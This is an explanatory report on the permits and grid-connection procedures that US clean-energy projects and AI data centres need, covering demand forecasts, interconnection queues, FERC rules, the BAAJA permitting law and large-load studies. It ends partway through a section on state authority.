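# Permitting and grid connection for clean energy to power AI data centres in the United States

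## The approvals a power project for a data centre needs

The largest data centres that train and run artificial intelligence models use as much electricity as a city. In the United States, a company that wants to supply one from a new solar farm, battery, geothermal plant or nuclear reactor must first get approvals from several authorities, because no single office can permit a plant. Federal agencies control public land and enforce environmental law, grid operators set the terms for connecting a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and states and counties decide much of the rest. Which approvals a project needs depends on its technology, its state and who owns the land. The federal part of this system changed on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA).

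### How much electricity data centres need

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about the average use of 800 American homes, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both units measure a rate, like the flow of water through a pipe. Watt-hours measure the total a customer uses over time. A data centre that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Grid studies mostly use megawatts because wires and transformers have to carry a customer's highest demand as well as its average. National forecasts often use terawatt-hours.

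The largest AI data centre now running is probably Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 MW as of November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures exclude cooling. Epoch adds about a fifth for cooling at peak for companies such as Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 could easily be measurement error.

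The record size for a single data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. A new power plant often waits more than two years just for its grid connection, and most of the pressure to shorten approvals comes from this difference in timing.

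Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range for 2030 of 521 to 843 TWh. It multiplies forecast shipments of servers and chips by the power each machine draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. The result depends most on the assumption about how hard AI chips work when answering users' requests. Assuming higher use and higher idle power raises the 2030 figure to 782 TWh.

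Spread over a year, 649 TWh is an average draw of about 74 GW. Data centres use only around half of the connection capacity they request, because they keep spare equipment and allow for maintenance, so Smith and colleagues double the average to estimate 148 GW of connections in 2030. Reaching that total would require adding 17.4 GW a year from 2024. The United States has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data-centre capacity in one year, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF, cited in Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). The two annual figures may measure capacity differently, but BloombergNEF also calculates that connecting 7.1 GW every year through 2035 would leave a shortfall of 19 GW, even after counting on-site gas plants.

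Two other forecasts for 2030 are similar. BloombergNEF also expects a share of around 12%, rising to 20% by 2035. Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF's base model projects about 118 GW of demand in 2030, while a separate model based on chip supply projects 207 GW by 2033. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives a range of 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. The International Energy Agency's forecast is much lower. Its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that total US demand will grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centres responsible for around half of the increase. On a system of roughly 4,100 TWh, that is a little over 200 TWh of new data-centre use by 2030, about half of what the Berkeley researchers expect.

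Utilities' forecasts probably run too high, partly because developers often approach several utilities about one project. Slides by the consultancy Grid Strategies, hosted by the state energy officials' association NASEO (2026), compare the utilities' combined forecast of about 90 GW of data-centre growth by 2030 with two benchmarks of 60 to 65 GW. The Berkeley forecast implies growth of about 52 GW in average draw from 2024, which fits the benchmarks better, since peak demand is always higher than the average. However, Smith and colleagues did not model limits on grid power in that forecast, so their 649 TWh is what the chips would use if all of them could get power.

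### Two connections, two procedures

Interconnection is the process of getting the permission and equipment to connect a power plant or a large customer to the grid. A power project for a data centre usually involves two interconnections, one for the plant and one for the data centre, and each needs its own approval.

The developer applies to the grid operator, or to the local utility where no regional operator exists, to connect the plant. Engineers study whether the lines around the site can carry the plant's output without overloading, and they list the network upgrades (new or stronger grid equipment) that the connection would require. The project waits in an interconnection queue until these studies are finished. The developer then signs an agreement that sets how much it must pay and when the plant may switch on.

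The data centre's developer applies to the utility that will serve the site. A sizeable data centre is a large load, a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own grid study. For a load, rather than a generator, engineers check whether the substations and lines can deliver that much power to the site and whether the region will have enough generation at the hour of highest demand. If that hour falls on a winter evening, a solar farm will be producing nothing, even if it generates as much energy over the year as the data centre uses.

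Most commonly, a technology company contracts to buy the output of a power plant far from its data centre, and each site connects to the grid separately. If one is delayed, the other can still open, because the data centre can use whatever power is available from the grid and the plant can sell to another buyer. Co-location, in which a plant directly supplies a data centre beside it, ties the two schedules together, though most developers of such sites still want a grid connection as backup. Developers who forgo a grid connection entirely avoid the queues for connecting both the plant and the data centre, but must build their own spare capacity.

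Developers who build power plants beside their data centres have mostly chosen gas so far. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a BloombergNEF study commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, attributes this choice to slow grid connections, the land that renewables need and their less controllable output. If developers built every gas plant they have announced beside US data centres, the added emissions would equal 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions. Slow approvals for clean plants and grid connections therefore raise emissions even when the data centre opens on time.

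### Who decides what

The division of authority dates largely from the Federal Power Act of 1935. Congress gave the federal government control of interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and left power plants, local distribution and sales to final customers mainly to the states.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules for connecting plants to the transmission system and the charges for using it. It does not permit solar farms, geothermal plants or reactors; the power plants it licenses are mainly hydropower. In much of the country, a grid operator applies FERC's rules. PJM, the largest, runs the transmission system and power market across all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, individual utilities run their own transmission systems and apply the rules themselves. Most of Texas has a separate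 grid that is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction and that the state's utility commission regulates.

State utility commissions set the rates and terms on which utilities serve customers, including data centres. If a utility wants to build a power plant and recover the cost from its customers, the commission usually has to agree that the plant is needed. The boundary between state and federal authority over large loads is now in dispute. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to write rules for large loads that connect directly to the transmission system.

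A project on federal land needs approval from the agency that manages it. The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, controls about a tenth of the country's land, nearly all of it in the West, and grants the rights-of-way and leases that solar and geothermal developers need to use that land. The Fish and Wildlife Service administers the Endangered Species Act on land. Other federal agencies must consult the service before approving a project that may affect a protected species. A private developer that needs no federal approval deals with the service only if the project is likely to harm such a species. The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill wetlands and streams that federal law protects.

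The NRC licenses civilian reactors on both private and public land, and it, rather than the states, regulates their radiation safety. A state can still refuse a reactor on economic grounds, and a county can have a say over the site.

Counties and cities control zoning. For a solar farm on private land, the county often decides whether the project can be built, and it can attach conditions to its permit on fencing, distance from houses and removal of the panels at the end of their life. Some states have given the decision on large plants to a state board instead. The data centre needs its own zoning approval, sometimes from a different county.

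### Which projects need which approvals

The table shows which approvals a plant that connects to the grid usually needs. The reactor column assumes a private site and a commercial licence from the NRC.

| Approval | Solar and batteries on private land | Solar and batteries on federal land | Geothermal on federal land | Small modular reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
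| Right to use federal land | No | Yes, a right-of-way or lease | Yes, a lease, then drilling and plant permits | No |
| NEPA review | Often none | Yes | Yes, often at several stages | Yes |
| Endangered species approval | Only if harm to a protected species is likely | Consultation if the project may affect one | Consultation if the project may affect one | Consultation if the project may affect one |
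| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Only if the project fills protected waters | Same | Same | Same |
| NRC licence | No | No | No | Yes |
| State siting or utility approval | Varies by state | Varies by state | Varies by state | Varies by state |
| County or city land-use approval | Yes, unless a state board decides | Mainly for roads and lines on private land | Mainly for roads and lines on private land | Usually, unless a state board decides |

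A small modular reactor is a reactor of up to about 300 MW, designed for factory production. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before making major decisions. The review can range from a short check against a list of exemptions to a full environmental impact statement. A "yes" in the NEPA row means only that the act applies, and an exemption may still spare the project a detailed study.

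NEPA binds federal agencies, not developers, and applies only where there is a "major Federal action". For example, the developer of a 200 MW solar farm with batteries on leased farmland signs leases with the landowners, a connection agreement with the grid operator and the local utility, and a land-use agreement with the county. Neither the grid operator's study nor the county's vote is a federal action, because neither body is a federal agency. If the panels stay clear of wetlands and protected species, no federal official has a project-specific decision to make, so NEPA does not apply.

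A project can still need federal environmental review if it receives a federal loan or grant, connects to a line that a federal power agency owns, needs a permit to harm a protected species, or crosses a stream in a way that requires the Army Corps' consent. Developers can often avoid the last two by moving panels and access roads. The Corps also has nationwide permits for small fills, and it completes the environmental review for those permits in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarizes a bill that, as introduced, would narrow the trigger for review further by lengthening the list of things that do not count as major federal actions.

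For many solar farms on private land, then, faster NEPA reviews would save little or no time, and county approval and the interconnection queue matter far more. The same solar farm on federal land would need a federal right-of-way, and that decision brings in NEPA. Geothermal developers face NEPA repeatedly, because much of the best-known resource lies under federal land in the West, where they need separate approvals to lease, drill and build. Reactors need federal review even on private land, because the NRC's licence is a federal action.

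### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

BAAJA began as S. 5653, which Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced on 30 September 2026 with Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. The four lead the Senate's environment and energy committees, and the act's two main divisions match the committees' jurisdictions. Division A, from the Committee on Environment and Public Works, amends NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act and covers the security of permits already granted. Division B, from the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, covers electric transmission, energy permitting and historic preservation. The Senate passed the measure by putting its text into H.R. 2347, an unrelated House bill on the taxation of damages for sexual abuse. The four senators'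 substitute, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), added a title on nuclear licensing to Division A and kept the tax measure as a short third division, so summaries of S. 5653 can't be relied on for every part of the law.

The Senate approved the bill by 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026. Fifteen Democrats voted for it and two Republicans against, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent in favour, according to *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump* (Geman, 2026). The bill was signed into law two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Renewable energy companies, the oil and gas industry, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the main union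 federation, all backed it. The League of Conservation Voters, many other environmental groups and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, opposed it, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026). They argued that it would ease the way for gas plants and pipelines and weaken communities' ability to challenge projects, while tribal groups feared a smaller role in historic preservation reviews. The law's effect now depends largely on the agencies that must write the new rules, chiefly FERC and the Interior Department. The bill as introduced gave every federal agency 180 days from enactment to revise its NEPA procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service. On that timetable, the revisions are due around 1 June 2027.

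## How new power plants connect to the grid

A solar farm on private land may need no federal environmental review, but it cannot sell power over the transmission grid without an interconnection agreement. Developers who signed one in 2025 had waited a median of well over three years, and developers of plants that opened that year had typically applied more than five years earlier. These figures come from the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles each year from the queues of grid operators and utilities. FERC ordered changes to the interconnection process in 2023. Several grid operators have since opened faster application tracks, and gas plants have taken most of the places in them.

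### One project's path through the queue

To connect a 200 MW solar farm with batteries, for example, a developer files a request with the grid operator, naming the substation or line where the plant would connect. Under FERC's current rules, the developer must control 90% of the land it needs when it files, and all of it by the final study (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, *Queued Up*, 2025 edition). FERC's standard procedures also require a $250,000 study deposit for a plant of this size, plus a larger deposit that the developer can lose by withdrawing.

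In the request, the developer chooses either network service or energy service. With network service, the grid must be able to deliver the plant's output even when lines are congested, so the plant can count towards the capacity the region needs at peak. With energy service, the plant can send only as much power as the lines have room for at the time. Outside Texas, developers had requested network service for 84% of the capacity waiting to connect at the end of 2024. Since 2010, requests for energy service have taken an average of 35 months to reach an agreement, compared with 36 months for network service.

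The grid operator then examines the request together with others from the same application window in a cluster study. Engineers model the grid as they expect it to look when the plants open, add every plant in the cluster, and simulate power flows at times of stress, including after the sudden loss of a line or generator. Where equipment would overload, they choose a network upgrade and estimate its cost. FERC requires the operator to divide that cost based on each project's impact, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains, so a project that causes 30% of an overload pays 30% of the upgrade cost.

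In most regions, the developer first learns the cost of connecting at this stage. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, consider this late discovery a main reason for crowded queues, because developers submit applications to find out where they can afford to build. They wrote the report, which reviews the seven regional grid operators, for Advanced Energy United, a trade group of clean energy companies.

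After seeing the results, the developer must either put down more money or withdraw. If withdrawals change the results enough, the operator repeats the study. Engineers next carry out a facilities study to determine the equipment, cost and construction schedule in detail. The developer can then sign the interconnection agreement.

Construction has become nearly as slow as the studies. Plants that opened in 2024 took a median of 35 months from agreement to operation, up from 19 months for those that opened in 2015, although Rand and colleagues had the dates for only about a quarter of operating projects. The causes of delay vary by region. PJM attributed 29% of changes to construction milestones between 2023 and 2025 to permitting and 23% to supply chains, problems that faster grid studies would not solve. It attributed only 11% to the companies that own the transmission lines, excluding testing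 delays. In the territory of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, transmission owners accounted for about 40% of delays.

### Why withdrawals force restudies

Suppose developers apply to connect five 200 MW projects to the same line. Together the projects would overload it, and the upgrade costs $100 million. If the five contribute equally to the overload, the developers owe $20 million for each project, or $100 per kilowatt.

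Two of the five developers have cheaper sites elsewhere and withdraw. The other three projects would still overload the line and need the same upgrade at the same total cost, so each now owes $33.3 million. One developer had budgeted at most $30 million and also withdraws. It would owe no withdrawal penalty under FERC's standard terms, because its costs rose by more than 25% between studies. The last two projects now owe $50 million each, two and a half times the first estimate. If they also withdraw, nobody pays for the upgrade, though five projects could have covered it at $20 million each.

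The operator no longer knows whether the upgrade is necessary, so it cannot just divide the same bill again. If the line has room for 450 MW, the last two projects fit without the upgrade and owe nothing, but if it has room for only 350 MW, they may have to pay $100 million to relieve a 50 MW overload, unless engineers can find a cheaper fix. Withdrawals also change the flows on neighbouring lines, which can remove one overload and expose another. Engineers therefore have to run the simulation again, and every new set of bills can lead to more withdrawals.

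PJM's Transition Cycle 1 cluster shrank similarly. It had 306 projects in its first phase, 216 in its second and 130 in its third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The system studies in these phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, respectively. PJM offered agreements to the last 130 projects, and by February 2026 it had filed agreements for 83 of them, about a quarter of the original group.

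Developers can receive large bills late in the process. RWE complained to FERC after PJM assigned it a $71.6 million upgrade in the last phase of that cluster. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026 but encouraged PJM to consider ways to make costs less uncertain. Costs can also fall sharply between phases, so a developer who withdraws after one estimate might have been able to afford the next. In the next cluster, total upgrade costs dropped from $15.5 billion to $5.2 billion between phases, largely because PJM had counted lines already approved through its regional transmission planning.

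### What is waiting, and how much gets built

At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of proposed generation and storage was waiting in US grid connection queues, according to the American Public Power Association. The total peaked at nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier. The queue is still far larger than the existing fleet of power plants, which was about 1,320 GW at the end of 2024. The table divides the queue by technology. Its last column comes from Rand and colleagues and covers requests filed between 2000 and 2019.

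| Technology | Waiting at end of 2025 | Change in 2025 | Share with a draft or signed agreement | Share of older requests in operation by end of 2024, by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 GW | −19% | 32% | 9% |
| Storage, almost all batteries | 749 GW | −16% | 22% | 5% |
| Gas | 253 GW | +86% | 18% | 17% |
| Wind | 220 GW | −19% | 33% | 15% |

At the end of 2024, connection queues nationwide held 5.3 GW of nuclear capacity and 1.8 GW of geothermal, a very small share of the total.

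Across all technologies, 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. These figures exclude later requests because many of those projects are still undecided. The completion rate is higher when measured by number of projects instead of megawatts (19% against 13% in the 2025 edition) because smaller projects finish more often.

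These rates overstate how often a serious project fails, because developers have often filed several requests for one plant to compare connection points, then withdrawn all but one. But more than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement, when the developer may have lost its buyer, permit or financing.

The median time to operation runs from the date a project entered the queue to the date it began commercial service, so it includes construction and any time the developer spent looking for a customer. It counts only plants that were finished, so a project still waiting after seven years does not affect it. In the 2025 edition, the median was 55 months for plants that opened in 2024, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. Texas supplied 55% of the 2024 sample, and its queue is usually faster than others, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer. Among plants that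 opened between 2010 and 2024, the median was 56 months for those above 200 MW and 18 months for those under 5 MW.

Other counts of the queue differ. S&P Global's *Five Key Takeaways from the 2026 US Interconnection Queues Analysis* (2026) counts 1,740 GW in June 2026, and *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, the firm that collects data for the Berkeley laboratory, counts 1,919 GW at the end of that month. Part of the difference may come from solar farms with batteries, because many operators do not publish battery capacity separately, so the Berkeley researchers estimate it. The amounts entering and leaving the queues are more informative than the totals. According to Interconnection.fyi, developers added 481 GW to the queues in 2025 and withdrew 733 GW, while 50 GW began operating.

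### Order 2023

FERC designed the older procedure in 2003 for a grid with fewer and larger plants (Seel 2025, *Queued Up*). Many operators studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. A developer could hold a place for little money, and one withdrawal could disrupt the studies of every request behind it. Clements, then a FERC commissioner, noted when she voted for the new rule that by 2023 the queues in MISO and PJM had reached 339 GW and 298 GW, each more than the capacity of all the plants then operating in its region.

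That rule, Order 2023, replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Operators must study requests in clusters and publish maps of where the grid has room. Developers must show that they control their land and pay deposits that grow as the studies proceed. A developer that withdraws can owe a penalty if its withdrawal harms other projects. The penalty rises to 20% of the developer's upgrade costs once it has signed a connection agreement.

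The order also set deadlines for operators. A cluster study must take no more than 150 days under the standard terms, though FERC has let some operators keep longer schedules. Operators previously had only to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time, but they now face fines of $1,000 to $2,500 for each business day that a study is late. The fines are small compared with the cost of a network upgrade, but they add up when a study is months late. Engineers must also consider cheaper alternatives to new lines, although Campbell and colleagues warn that operators can too easily treat this as a formality.

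Compliance has been slow. Operators filed their plans in May 2024, but MISO first applied the new terms to a cluster that began in January 2026, and FERC was still ordering changes to PJM's plan in April 2026. Most regional operators had moved to cluster studies before the order took effect, so its results are hard to separate from those of their own reforms.

Some of those reforms go further. MISO now caps each cluster at half of peak demand, after its 2022 cluster exceeded the whole region's demand. It also charges an automatic penalty for withdrawing once the first phase has begun, and developers withdrew about half of the requests in its 2023 cluster before that point. California's grid operator scores projects on readiness and on whether local lines have room, then studies only enough to fill 150% of the available capacity. Having fewer projects makes the studies easier, but Campbell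 and colleagues are less sure that the right projects are leaving, because a developer may withdraw a sound project when it can't tolerate the uncertainty.

A report that Advanced Energy United released in June 2026 found meaningful progress in every region over the previous 18 months, but no strong evidence yet that connections had become faster. The group's statement on the report gives a median wait of 60 months in 2025.

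Waits have shortened recently, according to Interconnection.fyi. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025. Projects that withdrew in the same period had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. The firm credits Order 2023 for the earlier withdrawals, which is plausible because studies that identify costs sooner let developers give up sooner. The order can explain little of the faster openings, because a plant that waited 4.8 years and opened in early 2026 applied in about 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. A median based on half a year of data can also shift if more of the plants happen to be in a fast region such as Texas.

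The shrinking queue is even weaker evidence. S&P Global attributes the falling share of renewables and batteries partly to the budget law of July 2025, which ended their tax credits earlier than planned. PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*), but PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog. When it closed its first new application window in April 2026, it had received 811 requests for 220 GW, including 105.8 GW of gas, 67.5 GW of storage, 17.9 GW of nuclear and only 14.8 GW of solar without batteries. PJM expects to issue agreements in one to two years, and these requests will be the first real test of that schedule.

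The clearest improvement is in signed agreements. California, Texas, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the Great Plains, each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025.

### Fast lanes and the charge that they favour gas

PJM, MISO and SPP all concluded that their ordinary queues would not deliver enough plants to meet rising demand, much of it from data centres. Each persuaded FERC to let selected projects move faster.

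| Fast lane | Who could enter | Projects admitted | Gas share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, Reliability Resource Initiative | Projects that PJM scored as useful at peak and likely to open soon | 51 projects, 11.8 GW | At least 65% |
| MISO, Expedited Resource Addition Study | Projects whose need a state regulator or similar authority had confirmed | 25 projects, 12.1 GW in the first two rounds | About 75% |
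| SPP, Expedited Resource Adequacy Study | Projects nominated by utilities that expected a shortfall | 36 projects, 13.3 GW | 72%, counting all fuel-burning and other thermal plants |

MISO also admitted solar, wind and battery projects in its first two rounds. SPP's single round included 1.7 GW of hybrid plants, 0.8 GW of batteries, 0.6 GW of solar and 0.5 GW of wind. MISO will keep admitting projects until it has admitted 68 or the programme expires in August 2027.

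SPP's fast lane is much quicker than its ordinary process. It closed to applications in October 2025, and SPP began offering agreements less than eight months later. Developers in the ordinary 2024 cluster, whose window closed in March 2025, can expect agreements in May 2027, more than two years later.

Critics object that newer projects are taking scarce grid capacity from projects that have waited for years. In SPP, engineers study the fast-lane projects ahead of the 2024 cluster, so projects studied later may have to pay for upgrades they would otherwise have avoided. The rules also favour utilities. SPP let only utilities and other bodies responsible for supply nominate projects, and independent developers in MISO have no direct way to get a regulator's confirmation. Many of the solar and battery developers that sell to technology companies are independent. Grid Strategies' *Interconnection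 Queue Rationing Reforms* (2025) calls such practices discriminatory, and opponents have taken SPP's programme to court.

SPP replied that the programme is a one-time measure until a better permanent process is in place, and that the region needs capacity soon. FERC accepted this. MISO answered that its fast-lane studies would not directly change the models or costs for projects in the ordinary queue. Critics note that because MISO studies the two groups separately, it can promise the same room on the grid to both, and that conflict will have to be resolved later.

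The rules of the three programmes allow renewables, but the selection criteria favour gas because they reward capacity that is available at peak demand. A gas plant earns much more credit for this than a solar farm of the same size. Gas makes up about 12% of the national queue but roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of fast-lane capacity. Some of this difference reflects what developers now want to build, since gas also accounts for nearly half of PJM's new ordinary cluster.

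Giving some projects priority has not solved the shortage of grid capacity. In the first phase of study, nine of PJM's fast-track projects, totalling about 6.6 GW, were each estimated to face connection costs of around $90 million or more, including one at $1.3 billion. Developers have since withdrawn 28% of the fast-track capacity, about the same share as in other clusters, even though PJM had chosen these projects because it judged them likely to be completed.

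PJM now has a second fast-track process, which FERC approved on 9 June 2026. PJM promises a connection agreement in ten months to up to ten projects a year. Each project must exceed 250 MW, have a state's commitment to speed up its permits and a financial commitment with a large customer, and be able to start operating within three years. The developer pays a nonrefundable $500,000 deposit. A large solar-and-battery plant or a reactor could meet the size requirement, but few reactors could meet the three-year limit. PJM also plans to study new plants and new loads together, as the next section explains.

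Congress is divided over such programmes. The House passed the GRID Power Act (*H.R. 1047*), which would let grid operators ask FERC to move dispatchable plants, those with controllable output, to the front of the queue. FERC would have 60 days to review each proposal, according to Utility Dive. A rival Democratic bill would limit FERC's ability to let particular types of generator jump ahead, according to an article posted by SEEC, a group of House Democrats who work on energy and the environment.

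### Reusing existing connections

A developer can avoid most of the queue by using an existing connection. Many gas plants run for only a few hundred hours a year, leaving their connections unused the rest of the time. With surplus interconnection service, a solar farm or battery can share such a connection as long as the combined output never exceeds the original limit. The grid can already carry that much power, so the grid operator can often approve the addition without a full cluster study or new upgrades.

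Order 2023 lets developers request surplus service as soon as the first plant has a signed agreement, instead of waiting for the plant to open. Grid operators' rules still vary widely. MISO presumes that an addition does no harm if the site stays within its existing limits. Developers have made measurable use of the service in both MISO and SPP. PJM removed most of its restrictions in 2025, including one that in practice stopped many batteries from charging from the grid, but few developers have applied. One likely reason is that a surplus project in PJM cannot get its own capacity rights without going through the ordinary queue, so it earns less. New York's operator does not offer the service.

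MISO, SPP and PJM let a replacement plant take over a retiring plant's grid connection at the same substation without joining the ordinary queue, unless the change would harm the grid. In PJM, the new plant must also connect at the same voltage and plan to open within three years. Batteries suit these sites because they need little land. A large solar farm may not fit beside an old coal plant, but it can be built on nearby fields and connected by a power line.

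Operators can also make more room on existing lines by installing automatic controls that cut a generator's output within moments if a line fails. California's operator says these controls have made room for about 21,000 MW of new connections. They become harder to manage as their number grows, and the state is beginning to reach the limit of how many it can manage.

### Automated studies and fixed fees

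Much of the delay inside a cluster study comes from preparing the computer model, which used to take months of manual work. SPP has cut the time to build its starting model from 12 weeks to two. MISO used automation to complete the first phase of its 2023 cluster study, which covered 351 requests, in about 90 days. Earlier clusters took more than two years to reach that point.

That has not yet made MISO's queue fast. The full process should take about a year but has been taking three to four, and MISO pushed back its schedule every month in the first half of 2026. Developers also distrust the early results. MISO's software selects upgrades by general rules, and transmission owners may not check them until later. Developers must nevertheless use the resulting cost estimates to decide whether to risk a penalty. If engineers have to correct the estimates in later phases, the time saved early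 on may be lost. Campbell and colleagues recommend that operators publish enough detail for developers to reproduce the calculations.

PJM is using AI at an earlier step, to check applications for missing or inconsistent information. The software could help its engineers meet the 91-day deadline for reviewing each window's requests, but it would not prevent the withdrawals that cause restudies.

SPP is making a more fundamental change. Its new process, which FERC approved in March 2026, sets a fixed price per megawatt before a developer applies. SPP plans the larger upgrades in advance and publishes a list of places where the grid has, or will have, room. By November 2025 it had identified 680 possible locations with space for 250 GW. A developer chooses a location and pays the fee, and engineers then study only the local equipment. SPP expects agreements to be signed 180 days after applications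 close, compared with at least a year before.

In the example of the five projects, each developer would know its share of the larger upgrade before applying, and that share would not rise if a neighbour withdrew. The fee shifts some of the risk to electricity customers, who share the cost of the planned lines and could pay for capacity that no plant uses. The outcome depends heavily on the size of the fee, which SPP had planned to post by the end of 2026. Speculative projects will return if it is too low, but only the largest developers may be able to pay it if it is too high.

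### Section 2110 of BAAJA

Section 2110 of BAAJA, titled "Expediting generator interconnection queues" in the U.S. Senate substitute, directly addresses generator queues. The act also gives FERC many other assignments, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, writes that the commission's main question is what order to do them in.

If FERC carries out the section through a new national rule, developers may wait years for the benefit. FERC issued Order 2023 in July 2023, but SPP will not apply its terms to a cluster until its new process begins in 2027, and the projects in that cluster will then need to be built. For a data centre due to open in 2028, a plant that already has a signed agreement or can share an existing connection is a safer source of new power than one that has yet to apply.

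## How data centres connect to the grid

A developer who wants to connect a data centre to the grid applies to the local utility, whose procedures may differ from those of neighbouring utilities. Many of these procedures are not in a federally approved tariff, the document that sets a grid operator's rules and prices. Power plants, by contrast, follow connection procedures that FERC has standardised since 2003. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC for national rules for large loads. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering six grid operators to defend or rewrite their own rules, and most of the replacements are still proposals.

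### How a utility studies a large load

The developer tells the utility where the data centre will be, how much power it will draw at full size and how quickly it will grow. Engineers then simulate equipment failures on the grid and design any network upgrades, as they do for a power plant. For a data centre, they simulate the grid's busiest hours.

Suppose two lines, each able to carry 500 MW, supply an area where existing demand peaks at 350 MW. Engineers plan for the failure of either line, so they can count on only 500 MW. That leaves 150 MW for a new customer at the peak hour. A 300 MW data centre would need an upgrade, perhaps a third line, and under ordinary rules it would not get full service until the upgrade was finished.

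Engineers must also check how the data centre's power demand changes from second to second. It can rise or fall faster than a factory's, and a brief voltage dip can cause many data centres to switch to backup generators at the same time. The sudden loss of so much demand can destabilise the grid, so PJM has proposed rules on when data centres must stay connected.

SPP adopted a procedure for large loads in January 2026. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the procedure covers new loads of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts and at least 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. The applicant pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if engineers need a detailed simulation of very fast electrical changes. SPP aims to finish the study in 90 days. An operating data centre must normally limit changes in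 its demand to 20 MW a minute, and the grid operator must be able to disconnect it remotely.

PJM leaves most of this work to the utilities that own the lines. The utilities study the data centre and plan the local upgrades, and PJM checks only that those upgrades would not harm the wider grid. PJM has no queue for loads. It learns about most proposed data centres when utilities ask it to raise its demand forecast. Twelve utilities did so in September 2026, according to PJM (2026).

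### Speculative and duplicate requests

If a developer asks three utilities for 500 MW each to find out which can supply power soonest, then builds only one data centre, the utilities' combined forecasts will include 1,000 MW that nobody will use. Engineers at all three utilities will have spent time on the project. Other applicants may be billed for upgrades needed only because a utility's study assumed the developer would build there.

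Texas had 438 GW of large-load requests when its regulators approved a new connection process, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. That is almost three times the data-centre connections that the Berkeley researchers expect nationwide in 2030. Forecasts can change quickly. ComEd, Chicago's utility, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional large-load demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had predicted a year earlier.

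PJM's *Planning* explains that PJM now asks utilities for evidence that each project is likely to go ahead, partly to avoid counting the same data centre twice. In January 2026, better forecasting methods lowered PJM's estimate of peak demand in 2030 by 875 MW, a small correction to a forecast that includes 30 GW of data-centre growth between 2024 and 2030.

As with power plants, the usual way to discourage speculative requests is to make applicants commit money and prove that they control their land. FERC found that SPP's study deposits would discourage speculation, but this seems optimistic. A large data centre costs billions of dollars, so a developer can easily risk $100,000 to learn when power will be available. Payments that grow as the study proceeds should work better. FERC has asked PJM to consider such payments, along with a rule that applicants disclose similar requests they have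 made elsewhere.

### Why states and utilities were in charge

The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states, and a data centre is usually a retail customer. For decades FERC had little reason to get involved, because demand grew slowly, utilities had a duty to serve new customers in their territories, and few customers were large enough to affect the grid beyond the nearest substations.

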